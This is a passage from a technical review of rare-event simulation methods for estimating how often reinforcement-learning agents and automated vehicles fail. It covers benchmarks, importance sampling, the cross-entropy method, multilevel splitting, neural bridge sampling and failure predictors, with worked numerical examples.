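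### How often the benchmarks produce violations

Uesato and colleagues argued in 2018 that constrained methods suit problems where costs are frequent and the aim is to keep their average low. They wrote that these methods were not designed for violations caused by rare events. The standard benchmarks still support their argument.

The best-known benchmarks are Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the more recent Safety-Gymnasium, in which simulated robots pursue goals under safety rules. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the violations in some of these tasks as touching hazards, displacing them, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's built-in limit is a total cost of 25 per episode, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as designed around such limits.

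*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit in a faster benchmark, which has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest version of a task where a robot visits goals among hazards, a standard algorithm that ignored costs averaged a cost of 100 per episode. A Lagrangian version averaged 24.9, which counts as safe. The Lagrangian version met the limit in 96% of the combinations of task and level, though often with low rewards. Constrained learning can therefore work well when costs are plentiful.

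The lowest average cost in the main CRAX results is 0.4 per episode. Costs aren't counts of accidents, since a robot can collect a small cost at each step it spends in a hazard, but 0.4 is 40,000 times the running example's expected cost of 0.00001. Each CRAX training run lasts 500 million steps, or 500,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy that crashed once in 100,000 episodes would crash about five times in the whole run. The final evaluation uses 128 episodes, and even if none of them had a crash, that would only show that p is below about 2%.

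Harder versions of these benchmarks don't make violations rarer. On the hardest level of the goal task, which has more hazards, the average cost of the algorithm that ignores costs nearly doubles, to 193. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on a first-person video game, has a setting where any contact with lava ends the episode. This makes mistakes more severe, but lava is a regular feature of the game. In another HASARD task, picking up too much makes the player drop every weapon, and a standard algorithm learned from reward alone to avoid the heavy weapons, evidently because it had dropped everything often enough.

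These benchmarks don't test whether constrained methods fail on rare costs, so none of this proves that they do. One CRAX result does support the objection. In two of the navigation tasks, every method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked noticeably exceeded the limit during training because, they say, the robot must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

Computing speed no longer rules out a benchmark with rare violations. CRAX can simulate around a million steps per second on its simpler tasks, so running the 300,000 crash-free episodes needed to support a crash probability p of 1 in 100,000 would take about five minutes. Training remains much harder, because collecting 100 crashes for one accurate update would take nearly three hours at the same speed.

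### Replaying rare events more often

*Prioritised replay* is meant to help a learner learn more from its few dangerous experiences. Ordinary replay draws experiences from the buffer with equal probability. Prioritised replay more often draws those where the network's prediction was most wrong, and gives them less weight to compensate. With full compensation, an experience drawn a hundred times as often counts a hundredth as much each time. The average update stays the same, but the rare experience influences training in many small steps instead of one large one.

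Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used this method for simulated city driving because the cost in their data was nearly always close to zero, with occasional spikes. Their cost measured risk to road users, combining the probability of a collision with the harm it would do. They set replay priorities from errors in predicting both reward and cost, and adjusted the balance between the two during training. They trained each policy for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

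Under the strictest cost limit, the policy with prioritised replay imposed an average risk of 0.071 on other road users, compared with 0.165 for the same design without it. A policy trained with no risk cost scored 0.398. Results varied widely, with spreads of 0.074 and 0.135 around the first two averages. Li and Okhrin also trained policies to minimise only the risk to the car being driven. For these policies, prioritised replay raised the risk to others slightly at the middle cost limit, from 0.128 to 0.157, but it lowered that risk in the other five comparisons. These figures are estimates of risk, not crash rates, and 75 scenes without a crash would only put an upper bound of about 4% on p.

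Replay can't supply a crash that never happened, and replaying recorded crashes more often doesn't always help. Lipton and colleagues tried sampling catastrophic states preferentially in their simple games and found no improvement over the ordinary network. A policy can also learn to avoid its recorded failures and still be unsafe. Uesato and colleagues reran their five humanoid policies from the starting positions that had caused falls during training. One of the five no longer fell from any of those positions, but it still fell from others.

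## Importance sampling

Measuring the running example's crash probability to within 10% takes about 10 million ordinary trips, because nearly all of them are safe. *Importance sampling* draws test situations from a *proposal distribution* in which failures are common, and then corrects for having drawn them too often. A few hundred trips are enough if the proposal is good, but a bad proposal can produce an estimate that looks precise and is badly wrong.

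### The estimator

Let f(x) be the nominal probability density of situation x and g(x) its density under the proposal. As before, c(x) is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A tester draws n situations from g, runs each of them, and computes

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. If a situation is a thousand times as common under the proposal as on real roads, a crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

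The estimate is right on average because g cancels:

E[c(X) w(X)] = ∫ c(x) (f(x)/g(x)) g(x) dx
= ∫ c(x) f(x) dx = p.

Importance sampling requires the proposal density g(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur, which is known as the support condition. If a proposal never produces rain, the estimate leaves out every crash in the rain, however many trips the testers run.

The best proposal is the one with the least variance. The variance would be zero if c(x)w(x) had the same value on every draw. Since its average is p, that value would have to be p, so c(x)f(x)/g(x) = p. Solving for g gives

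g*(x) = c(x) f(x)/p.

This ideal proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to failures. Every run drawn from it fails and has weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers can't use it, because its formula contains p, the number they are trying to find, and drawing from it would require knowing in advance which situations lead to failure. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) explains that it still provides a benchmark, since a good proposal should be close to it.

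### 480 trips instead of 10 million

Write t for the running example's crash threshold of 4.26. Suppose the testers draw hazard scores from a normal distribution centred at t instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 1. Half of the trips now end in a crash. The importance weight is

w(x) = exp(−tx + t²/2),

so a crash at a score of 4.26 counts as about 1/8,700 of a crash. A crash at a score of 5 counts as about 1/204,000, because such trips are even rarer on real roads.

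To find the error, the testers need the average squared contribution of one trip. Completing the square in the exponent gives

E[c(X) w(X)²] = e^(t²) × P(X > 2t) ≈ 6.07 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where the probability on the right is under the nominal distribution. Dividing by p², which is about 1.045 × 10⁻¹⁰, gives 5.8, and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 4.8 per trip. The relative error after n trips is therefore √(4.8/n), which reaches 10% at about 480 trips. At one simulated trip per minute, that takes eight hours instead of 19 years.

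### A failure mode that the proposal misses

Now suppose the car also crashes whenever the score is below −4.26, perhaps because it drives too fast when the road looks empty. The true p doubles to about 2 in 100,000. Testers who don't know about the new failure mode keep the same proposal, centred at 4.26.

The support condition still holds, because a normal curve is above zero everywhere, and the estimate is still right on average. But this proposal produces a score below −4.26 only about 8 times in 10^18 draws. The testers' 480 trips will almost certainly contain only crashes of the old kind, so their estimate will still be about 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10%. The true value is ten standard errors higher. Running a hundred times as many trips would reduce the standard error to about 1%, but the estimate would almost certainly remain about 1 in 100,000.

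The small error isn't reassuring, because the testers calculate it from the weights they have seen, and nearly all of the true variance comes from crashes they haven't seen. A crash below −4.26 has a weight of at least 660 billion. If one turned up among the 480 trips, the estimate would exceed a billion, for a probability that can't exceed 1. The estimator is right on average only because these huge overestimates, which occur about once in 10^17 trips, balance all the underestimates. Given the true variance, reducing the error to 10% would take about 9 × 10^18 trips, compared with 5 million for plain sampling. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) call the variance estimated from the sample inherently unreliable for judging whether importance sampling has converged.

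*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for convergence. As failures become rarer, the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a failure drawn from the nominal distribution, as real failures are, becomes negligible compared with np. For the car with two failure modes, half of the real crashes have weights of around a trillion, so n would have to be far above 10^17. The testers can't discover this from their own trips, because the condition depends on failures as they occur on the road, while the trips produce failures drawn from the proposal.

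### Covering every mode, or only the likeliest

The standard remedy is to use a mixture as the proposal, with one component centred on each failure region. If the testers draw half of their scores from a normal distribution centred at 4.26 and half from one centred at −4.26, about 480 trips again give 10% error, this time relative to the correct p. The testers can only do this if they know that the second region exists.

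*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that can find the failure regions of some small models. It solves an optimisation problem to find the likeliest failure, excludes the part of the input space which that failure covers, and repeats until no failures remain. This guarantees an efficient proposal, but the algorithm needs full access to the model and inputs that follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. It also takes a lot of computing. In a later experiment with a network that read handwritten digits and had only two 20-neuron layers, the search took a week to find the first 100 centres, and there may have been many more.

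That experiment appears in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which argues that missing a failure region is often harmless. In one test, a random walk could cross a barrier at any of ten steps, giving ten failure regions of differing importance. A proposal centred only on the most likely region gave a probability of 9.15 in 100 million, and one covering all ten gave 9.23. For the digit reader, using anywhere from 1 to 41 centres made no noticeable difference. The paper also proves, under standard assumptions, that covering only the most likely regions is enough when failures are very rare and the number of runs is moderate. In that case, the other regions contribute little to p, and the enormous variance they cause comes from events that almost never happen in an actual experiment.

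In the running example, if the second failure mode began at −5 instead of −4.26, it would add less than 3% to p, and the testers could safely miss it. At −4.26 the two modes are equally likely, so by the theorem the proposal must cover both. But testers who have found one failure region usually can't tell whether it is the most likely one. Bai and colleagues (2021) themselves warn of underestimation and recommend covering all the regions where feasible.

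### Long episodes and unstable weights

The running example has one random number per trip, but a real episode may involve thousands. The episode's importance weight is a product of ratios, one for each random number. Xu and colleagues bound each ratio by keeping the proposal's probability for an event at or above a fixed floor. On their small lava grid, where episodes lasted a few steps, their method needed about 550 episodes to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,300 for plain sampling, and its results varied less. But the product can still be large even when each ratio is bounded. If each ratio can be as large as 1.1, the product over 100 steps can be almost 14,000.

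Suppose each trip in the running example also involves 100 standard normal numbers that don't affect crashes, such as small movements of distant cars. The testers don't know this, so their proposal shifts the mean of each one by 0.3. Each shift multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.09, so all 100 multiply it by e^9, or about 8,100. The number of trips needed for 10% error, calculated from the variance, rises from 480 to 4.7 million, about half of what plain sampling needs. With 200 irrelevant numbers, it rises to 38 billion.

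The weights have *degenerated*, meaning that most are close to zero and a few very large ones determine the estimate. Testers often measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how the effective sample size falls as the proposal moves away from the distribution of interest. In the example with 100 irrelevant numbers, the shifts alone reduce the effective sample size of 10,000 trips to about one.

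Calculations based on variance can exaggerate how many runs are necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, if the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much, the required number is roughly

n ≈ exp(D), where D = E[log(g*(X)/g(X))]

and the average is over real failures. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the proposal g is from the ideal g*. For plain sampling, the formula gives 1/p. By this measure, shifting 100 irrelevant numbers multiplies the required trips by about 90, not 8,100, but shifting 200 multiplies them by 8,100. The growth is still exponential.

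The same effect occurs with coin tosses. Suppose someone studies a coin that lands heads 60% of the time by tossing a fair coin and reweighting the results. By the corresponding formula, they need only a handful of samples if each sample is a sequence of 100 tosses, but about 560 million if each is a sequence of 1,000.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* searches for a good proposal automatically. The tester chooses a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with a movable mean, and the method looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal. It works as follows:

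1. Draw a batch of situations from the current proposal, usually starting with the nominal distribution, and run them.
2. Rank the runs by a measure of danger and keep the worst fraction, typically between 1% and 20%. If more than that fraction are failures, keep all the failures.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs that remain, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the runs kept are all failures and the proposal stops changing. Then fix the proposal and draw new runs to estimate p.

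In the running example with one failure mode, suppose the testers rank trips by hazard score and keep the worst 10%. In the first batch, these trips score above about 1.28 and average 1.76. The testers draw the second batch from a normal distribution centred at 1.76, and the refitted mean is 3.32. More than a tenth of the third batch crashes, so the testers keep all the crashes, and the mean moves to 4.47. This proposal is as efficient as the one centred at 4.26, and the testers found it in three rounds without knowing the threshold.

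They needed a graded measure of danger because, if they had recorded only whether each trip crashed, the first batch would almost always have contained no crashes, leaving nothing to refit with. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) start with a looser definition of a crash, such as coming within some distance of another car, and tighten it each round. When no graded measure leads towards failures, testers need other methods, such as collecting failures from weaker agents.

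The search can also miss a failure mode. Suppose the car crashes above 4.26 and below −4.26, and the testers rank trips by distance from zero. If they start with a proposal centred at 2, they will almost never draw a dangerous trip on the negative side, and the search will settle on the positive side. If they start at zero, the worst trips on the two sides average out to about zero, so the mean doesn't move. A mixture with two movable centres could fit both modes, but it can still lose one. Huang and colleagues point out that if a batch contains no failures from some part of a mixture, refitting sets that part's probability to zero, where it stays. This can violate the support condition and bias the estimate. They recommend giving each part a minimum probability, for example 1%.

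### Lane changes

Early driving studies applied the method to a single manoeuvre, in which a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. Zhao, Lam and colleagues built their nominal distribution from about 173,700 recorded lane changes in which the gap between the two cars was closing. Each simulated lane change depended on the other car's speed, the size of the gap, and the time to collision. The simulated automated car had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo.

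They reported that their method was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving, but this compares miles driven, and much of the gain comes from skipping the miles between lane changes. For conflicts, in which the cars come too close without necessarily colliding, the method needed 364 simulations instead of 5,900, about 16 times fewer. The remaining factor of about 170 in the reported speed-up for conflicts comes from simulating only the lane changes.

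Importance sampling saves more simulations when the event is rarer. Huang and colleagues used the same recordings but fitted the ordinary and extreme parts of the data separately. They estimated a crash probability of 7.4 in 10 million per lane change from 7,840 simulations, where plain sampling would have needed 55 million for the same accuracy. Finding the proposal distribution took another 24,000 simulations, and counting those reduces the speed-up from 7,000-fold to about 1,700-fold.

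Sarkar and Czarnecki later studied the same manoeuvre in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They objected that the cross-entropy method gives a probability but little insight into the behaviour that causes the danger. They built their proposals from eight driving styles, such as cutting in fast and close, and reported a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method.

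### Highway driving with a complete system

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its surroundings. A photorealistic simulator reproduced about two kilometres of the I-80 highway in California, with the tested car and five others that followed policies trained to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic. The search could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters of the network that controlled the other cars. In all, each situation had about 500 dimensions.

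The researchers tested one policy that relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and another that also used camera images. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, so their results are not crash rates. In runs drawn from the learned proposals, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Many of the most dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car.

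For the lidar policy at the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs from the learned proposal gave an estimate of 2.0 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.9. The same number of plain runs also gave 2.0, with a standard error of 1.4. A baseline of 1.3 million plain runs gave 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3. O'Kelly and colleagues report that, across policies and thresholds, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

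These figures leave out the runs used to find the proposal. For the lidar policy, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times as many as the estimate. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 0.5 in 100,000 at the strictest threshold, compared with 0.9 for importance sampling. The method did better for the camera policy, where the researchers reused the settings they had already tuned and the search took only 20,000 runs. At that policy's strictest threshold, 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of 5.9 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1.8, whereas 70,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 3.

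The speed-up is much smaller than in the lane-change studies, and a likely reason is that the search has about 500 dimensions instead of three. With that many dimensions, O'Kelly and colleagues had to restrict the search to keep the weights numerically stable and the other drivers realistic. For example, the search could shift the average of each of the 404 network numbers by at most 0.01. They left methods that scale better with dimension to future work.

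The importance sampling estimates also tended to be low. For the camera policy, they were lower than the plain sampling estimates at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the two estimates were 19 and 43 in 100,000. For the lidar policy, they were below the 1.3-million-run baseline at three of the four thresholds. Most of these gaps are within two standard errors, and the same runs contribute to several thresholds, so this may be chance. But a missed failure mode or degenerate weights would also usually make the estimates too low.

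## Finding the failure region when almost no run fails

Importance sampling saves runs only once testers have a proposal distribution that produces failures, and they normally choose one by looking at past failures. The humanoid in Uesato and colleagues' study fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 30 falls would take about 3.3 million episodes. That many episodes would already be enough to estimate p to within about 18% by counting falls, without importance sampling. To choose a proposal with fewer runs, testers have to learn something from runs that don't fail, use failures from a weaker agent, or assume something about the shape of the failure region.

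### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Runs that don't fail are informative if some of them come closer to failure than others. *Multilevel splitting*, which dates from 1951, uses a danger score to turn one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones:

1. Draw N situations from the nominal distribution, run them, and record each one's danger score.
2. Choose a level that about a tenth of the runs exceed, and discard the rest.
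3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N situations again.
4. Change each copy slightly, many times over. Reject any change that takes the score below the level, and accept changes towards less likely situations only some of the time, so that the copies spread out over the dangerous region as the nominal distribution would.
5. Choose a higher level and repeat until the level is failure itself. Then multiply the shares of runs that passed each level.

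In the running example, the levels would be hazard scores of about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. One trip in ten passes the first level, and one in ten of those passes the next, so

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

Each estimated share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and over five levels these add up to about 45/N. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 4,500 trips per level, or 22,500 in all, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. This assumes that the copies at each level are independent, but they start as duplicates, and each small change to a copy requires another simulated trip. If each copy needs 20 changes to stop resembling the original, the total rises to about 365,000 trips.

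When much of the randomness occurs during the episode, testers can copy unfinished runs instead. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes saving the simulator's complete state whenever a run reaches the next level, then restarting from that state with new random draws.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested splitting on problems with known answers. Their first network had six inputs and predicted whether two cars would collide. It came with 500 properties, each a requirement on its output over some range of inputs. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of these properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed the 8 rarest violations. A typical splitting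 run took 3 seconds, and a plain sampling run took about 3 minutes.

Each splitting run made 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 copies at every level, or about 10 million network evaluations per level. That is practical for a tiny network, but a driving simulator that takes a minute per trip would need 19 years for one level. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million adjustable numbers, where Webb and colleagues used only 300 copies. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with the result of an hour of plain sampling.

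If failure is impossible, the levels keep rising indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A violation proves that the network can fail, but a reported zero is only a statistical conclusion. They add that the method suits failures that arise by chance. An attacker could still exploit a failure region too small for splitting to find.

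### Choosing the danger score

The best possible score is the *committor*, the probability that a run will end in failure given its current state. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) points out that computing it is usually much harder than estimating p. According to *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022), people in practice choose a score from intuition or loose qualitative knowledge.

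A poorly chosen score can direct the search away from failures. Suppose testers score each trip by how close the car comes to another vehicle. A trip where the car is about to skid off an empty road gets a low score, so the first round will probably discard it, and later rounds will concentrate on tailgating.

In theory, a poor score can do only limited harm to adaptive splitting. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) reports that, with many copies, the method's variance is at most twice that of plain sampling with the same number of runs, whatever the score. The variance of importance sampling has no such bound. But the bound is of little use when plain sampling would see no failures at all, and the comparison leaves out the extra simulation that splitting needs.

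Splitting doesn't help when the score only records whether a run failed. If every trip scores 0 unless it crashes, all 4,500 trips in a first batch will almost certainly score 0. No level then separates the best tenth from the rest, and choosing survivors at random only repeats plain sampling. The cross-entropy method fails for the same reason. Methods that follow the slope of the score also fail, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the edge of the failure region, where it is undefined.

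Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not comparing their method with splitting or cross-entropy. But they defined a fall as the humanoid's head dropping below a fixed height, so they could have used the lowest head height in each episode as a graded score. This score might not have helped much if the humanoid usually either stands firmly or topples completely, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have.

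### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting cuts off abruptly at each level and ignores the direction in which danger increases. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, changed both. Let s(x) be a safety score, with failure when it falls to a threshold γ or below. Their method samples from a series of distributions with density proportional to

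f(x) × exp(−β × max(0, s(x) − γ)),

where f is the nominal density. At β = 0 this is the nominal distribution. As β grows, safe situations become less and less likely, until almost only failures remain. The method chooses each new β from the progress of the previous round.

The method moves the samples using the slopes of both the safety score and the nominal density, so they head towards danger without drifting into situations that hardly ever occur. It then estimates how much total probability remains from one distribution to the next by comparing both with a "bridge" distribution between them. The comparison is accurate when neighbouring distributions overlap, so a neural network learns to warp each one into roughly a standard bell curve, which increases the overlap and makes the region easier to explore.

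Sinha and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of system:

- **A car that must build up momentum to climb a hill.** Engineers had formally verified its neural controller, but only for a car starting at rest. A slight random starting speed was enough to produce failures.
- **Two rocket designs landing in gusty wind.** A hundred numbers described the gusts, and a landing more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad counted as a failure.
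- **Two agents driving a simulated racing car from images.** Their average rewards were nearly equal, at 903 and 899, and a failure was a reward of 150 or less.

Every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs depending on the system. Typical relative errors over ten trials were:

| System | True p, per 100,000 | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
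| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

To match neural bridge sampling, plain sampling would have needed about 100 times as many runs for the first rocket but only 2.5 times as many for the hill-climbing car. Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the car because the failure region had a very irregular shape and the copies explored it badly. The racing figures cover only the spread between trials, since even 2 million plain runs didn't establish the true values precisely. A consistent error in one direction may not show up in them.

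The racing simulator couldn't compute the slope of the score, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a simpler statistical model to the score and used that model's slope instead. The method can therefore be used with ordinary simulators, but it still only works if the score changes gradually.

Researchers can also use a graded score to train a program that generates failures directly. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances that bring a system progressively closer to failure. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, its samples matched the true failures better than the baseline methods' samples did. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21% of the sensor errors generated by such a model caused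 a collision. The cross-entropy method missed two prominent failure regions in one of the same traffic scenarios. The researchers evaluated the generated failures by comparing them with failures found by plain sampling, so the collisions can't have been extremely rare.

### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

A developer who has only a yes-or-no signal may still have many recorded failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. Uesato and colleagues used these to train a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from a starting situation and a description of the agent. The description gives how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. They left out the start of training, when agents fail constantly, and used the last 150,000 episodes for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.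 The driving agent raced around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophe.

The search draws many starting situations from the nominal distribution (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), uses the predictor to pick the most dangerous one, and runs the agent only on that one. If the agent doesn't fail, the search draws a new set. Choosing from a fresh random set each time, instead of searching for the single worst situation overall, gives some protection against errors in the predictor.

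Estimating p requires a proposal distribution. Let r(x) be the chance of failure from starting situation x. A run from x fails with probability r(x), so the average squared contribution to an importance sampling estimate with proposal density g is

∫ r(x) f(x)²/g(x) dx.

The proposal that makes this smallest is

g(x) = f(x) √r(x) / Z,

where Z is the average of √r(x) over the nominal distribution. If the starting situation settles the outcome, r is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing, and this is the ideal proposal for ordinary importance sampling. The square root matters when luck during the episode also plays a part. Suppose one kind of track always causes a crash, and another kind is 100 times as common but causes a crash once in 100 runs. Both contribute equally to p. The formula draws the second kind ten times as often as the first, because the tester needs more runs to measure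 a risk that only occasionally shows itself.

To sample from this proposal, the tester draws a situation from the nominal distribution, accepts it with probability √r(x) using the predictor's estimate of r, and runs the agent only on accepted situations. Each failure has weight Z/√r(x). An inaccurate predictor makes the failure-rate estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the proposal meets the support condition.

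Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task and measured the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. For the median humanoid agent, random search needed 110,000 episodes and guided search needed 33. For the median driving agent, random search needed 1,000 and guided search needed 5. The speedup is smaller when the time spent training the predictor is included. Random search took 77 hours to find a humanoid fall, while guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor, making it about 61 times faster overall. For driving, guided search was 27 times faster overall.

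Replaying the situations that had caused failures during training worked less well. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid, and it didn't work for driving at all. The driving agents had trained on tracks with unusually sharp turns, so fewer than 20 of their recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and none of those tracks caused another crash when replayed.

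The guided method helped less with estimating p than with finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to reflect all the ways the system fails. To come within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 (34 times fewer) and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000 (about 14 times fewer).

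Uesato and colleagues argue that these results show good coverage of the failures, since the estimates would have been very erratic if the predictor had missed some of them. They could check the estimates against the true rates, which they had measured with 20 million plain humanoid episodes and 5 million driving ones. But a factor of three is a lenient standard, since an estimator that missed half of all failures and measured the rest accurately would meet it.

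The more efficient estimates also helped in choosing between agents. Of the 50 saved versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during plain testing, so plain testing couldn't rank them. Guided testing quickly exposed the weak versions and made the choice more than three times as reliable.

### When weak and strong agents fail differently

The method assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a product,

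r(x, agent) = (difficulty of x) × (weakness of the agent).

The predictor can learn how difficult each situation is from weak agents, which fail much more often. Its predictions don't have to match the final agent's overall failure rate, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the ranking of situations or the proposal distribution.

This can fail. Suppose early versions of the car in the running example drive slowly and crash on trips with a hazard score above 2. Further training teaches the car to handle every demanding trip, but also to speed when the road looks empty. The final version crashes only when the score is below −4.26, so p is still 1 in 100,000. The predictor has learned from the early versions to assign a failure probability of nearly 1 to scores above 2 and, say, 1 in 100 million to all others.

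The guided search now picks a demanding trip every time, but it finds a crash only once in about 23 million trips. A random search would find one in about 100,000 trips, so the guided search is roughly 230 times slower. Its estimate is still right on average.

A partial change is more misleading. If the final car crashes equally often in the old way (above 4.26) and the new way, 230,000 guided trips would produce about 100 crashes, almost certainly all of the old kind. Because they missed the new kind, the testers would underestimate p by half, yet their estimated error would be small.

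Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough if the failures look nothing alike, and they describe some safeguards. Weaker agents fail more often, so the predictor usually overestimates the danger. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that compares each situation with the 32 most similar ones on record and raises its estimate when none is close. This wouldn't help with the speeding car, because the record contains many empty roads on which the slow versions drove safely.

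Another safeguard is to use half the runs for plain sampling and rely on its estimate if it finds several failures. The combined method then takes at most twice as long as plain sampling. In the example with both kinds of crash, 230,000 plain trips run alongside the guided ones would produce about five crashes, two or three of them of the new kind. But with a sharper predictor of the old failures, a few hundred guided trips could be enough to produce the 100 crashes, and the same number of plain trips would almost certainly produce none.

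There is limited evidence on how often real agents behave like the speeding car. The two tasks of Uesato and colleagues support the assumption for agents from the same training run. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo found some transfer between quite different driving programs. They trained a model on simulated collisions and near misses by several programs under development, and without further adjustment it identified recorded scenes that were difficult for a new program trained by imitation. However, they designed the model to capture difficulty common to all the programs and average out each one's peculiarities, so it would miss a failure peculiar to the new program.

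### An estimate that errs upward

The worst mistakes in these methods are underestimates that look precise. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) estimates an upper bound on p instead of p itself. Its method, deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation, finds a region that contains every failure and possibly some safe situations, so the probability of landing in that region is at least p.

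Guaranteeing that the region contains every failure requires assuming *orthogonal monotonicity*, meaning that if a situation causes a failure, so does any situation at least as extreme in every respect. A single safe run therefore shows that every milder situation is safe too. For example, if a car stays safe when the car ahead brakes at a certain strength on a road with a certain amount of ice, it must also stay safe with any combination of weaker braking and less ice. On a graph of braking against ice, these combinations form a rectangle. The tester combines the rectangles from all the safe runs and treats everything outside them as a failure.

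In the running example, if a trip with a hazard score of 4.1 is safe, so is every trip with a lower score. The upper bound on the failure probability is then P(X > 4.1), or about 2 in 100,000, twice the true value. If the highest-scoring safe trip scored only 3, the bound would be 135 in 100,000. Safe runs closest to the failure region therefore give the tightest upper bound, which holds even if no run has failed. A failed run gives a lower bound in the same way, because every more extreme run must also fail.

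The combined rectangles have a jagged edge with many corners, and an efficient proposal needs a separate component for each one. To reduce the number of components, the method trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then makes it more conservative until every situation it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. The network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so an optimisation program can find the most likely point in each part of the region classified as failure and centre a component there. The final importance sampling uses the network's classifications and needs no further simulation.

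Arief and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial two-dimensional problem with two important failure regions and a failure probability as low as 4 in 10^24. A cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about half, though its estimated error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The new method's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value, even though it had learned the failure region from the flawed cross-entropy samples.

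They also simulated an automated car following a human driver who changed acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. In one version of the test, the proposal needed 5,644 components with rectangles alone, but only 42 when the neural network smoothed the boundary. They calculate that the method could check whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million by running 1,000 simulations in about 400 seconds. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months. The true probability in this test is unknown, so the results don't show how far the upper bound is above it.

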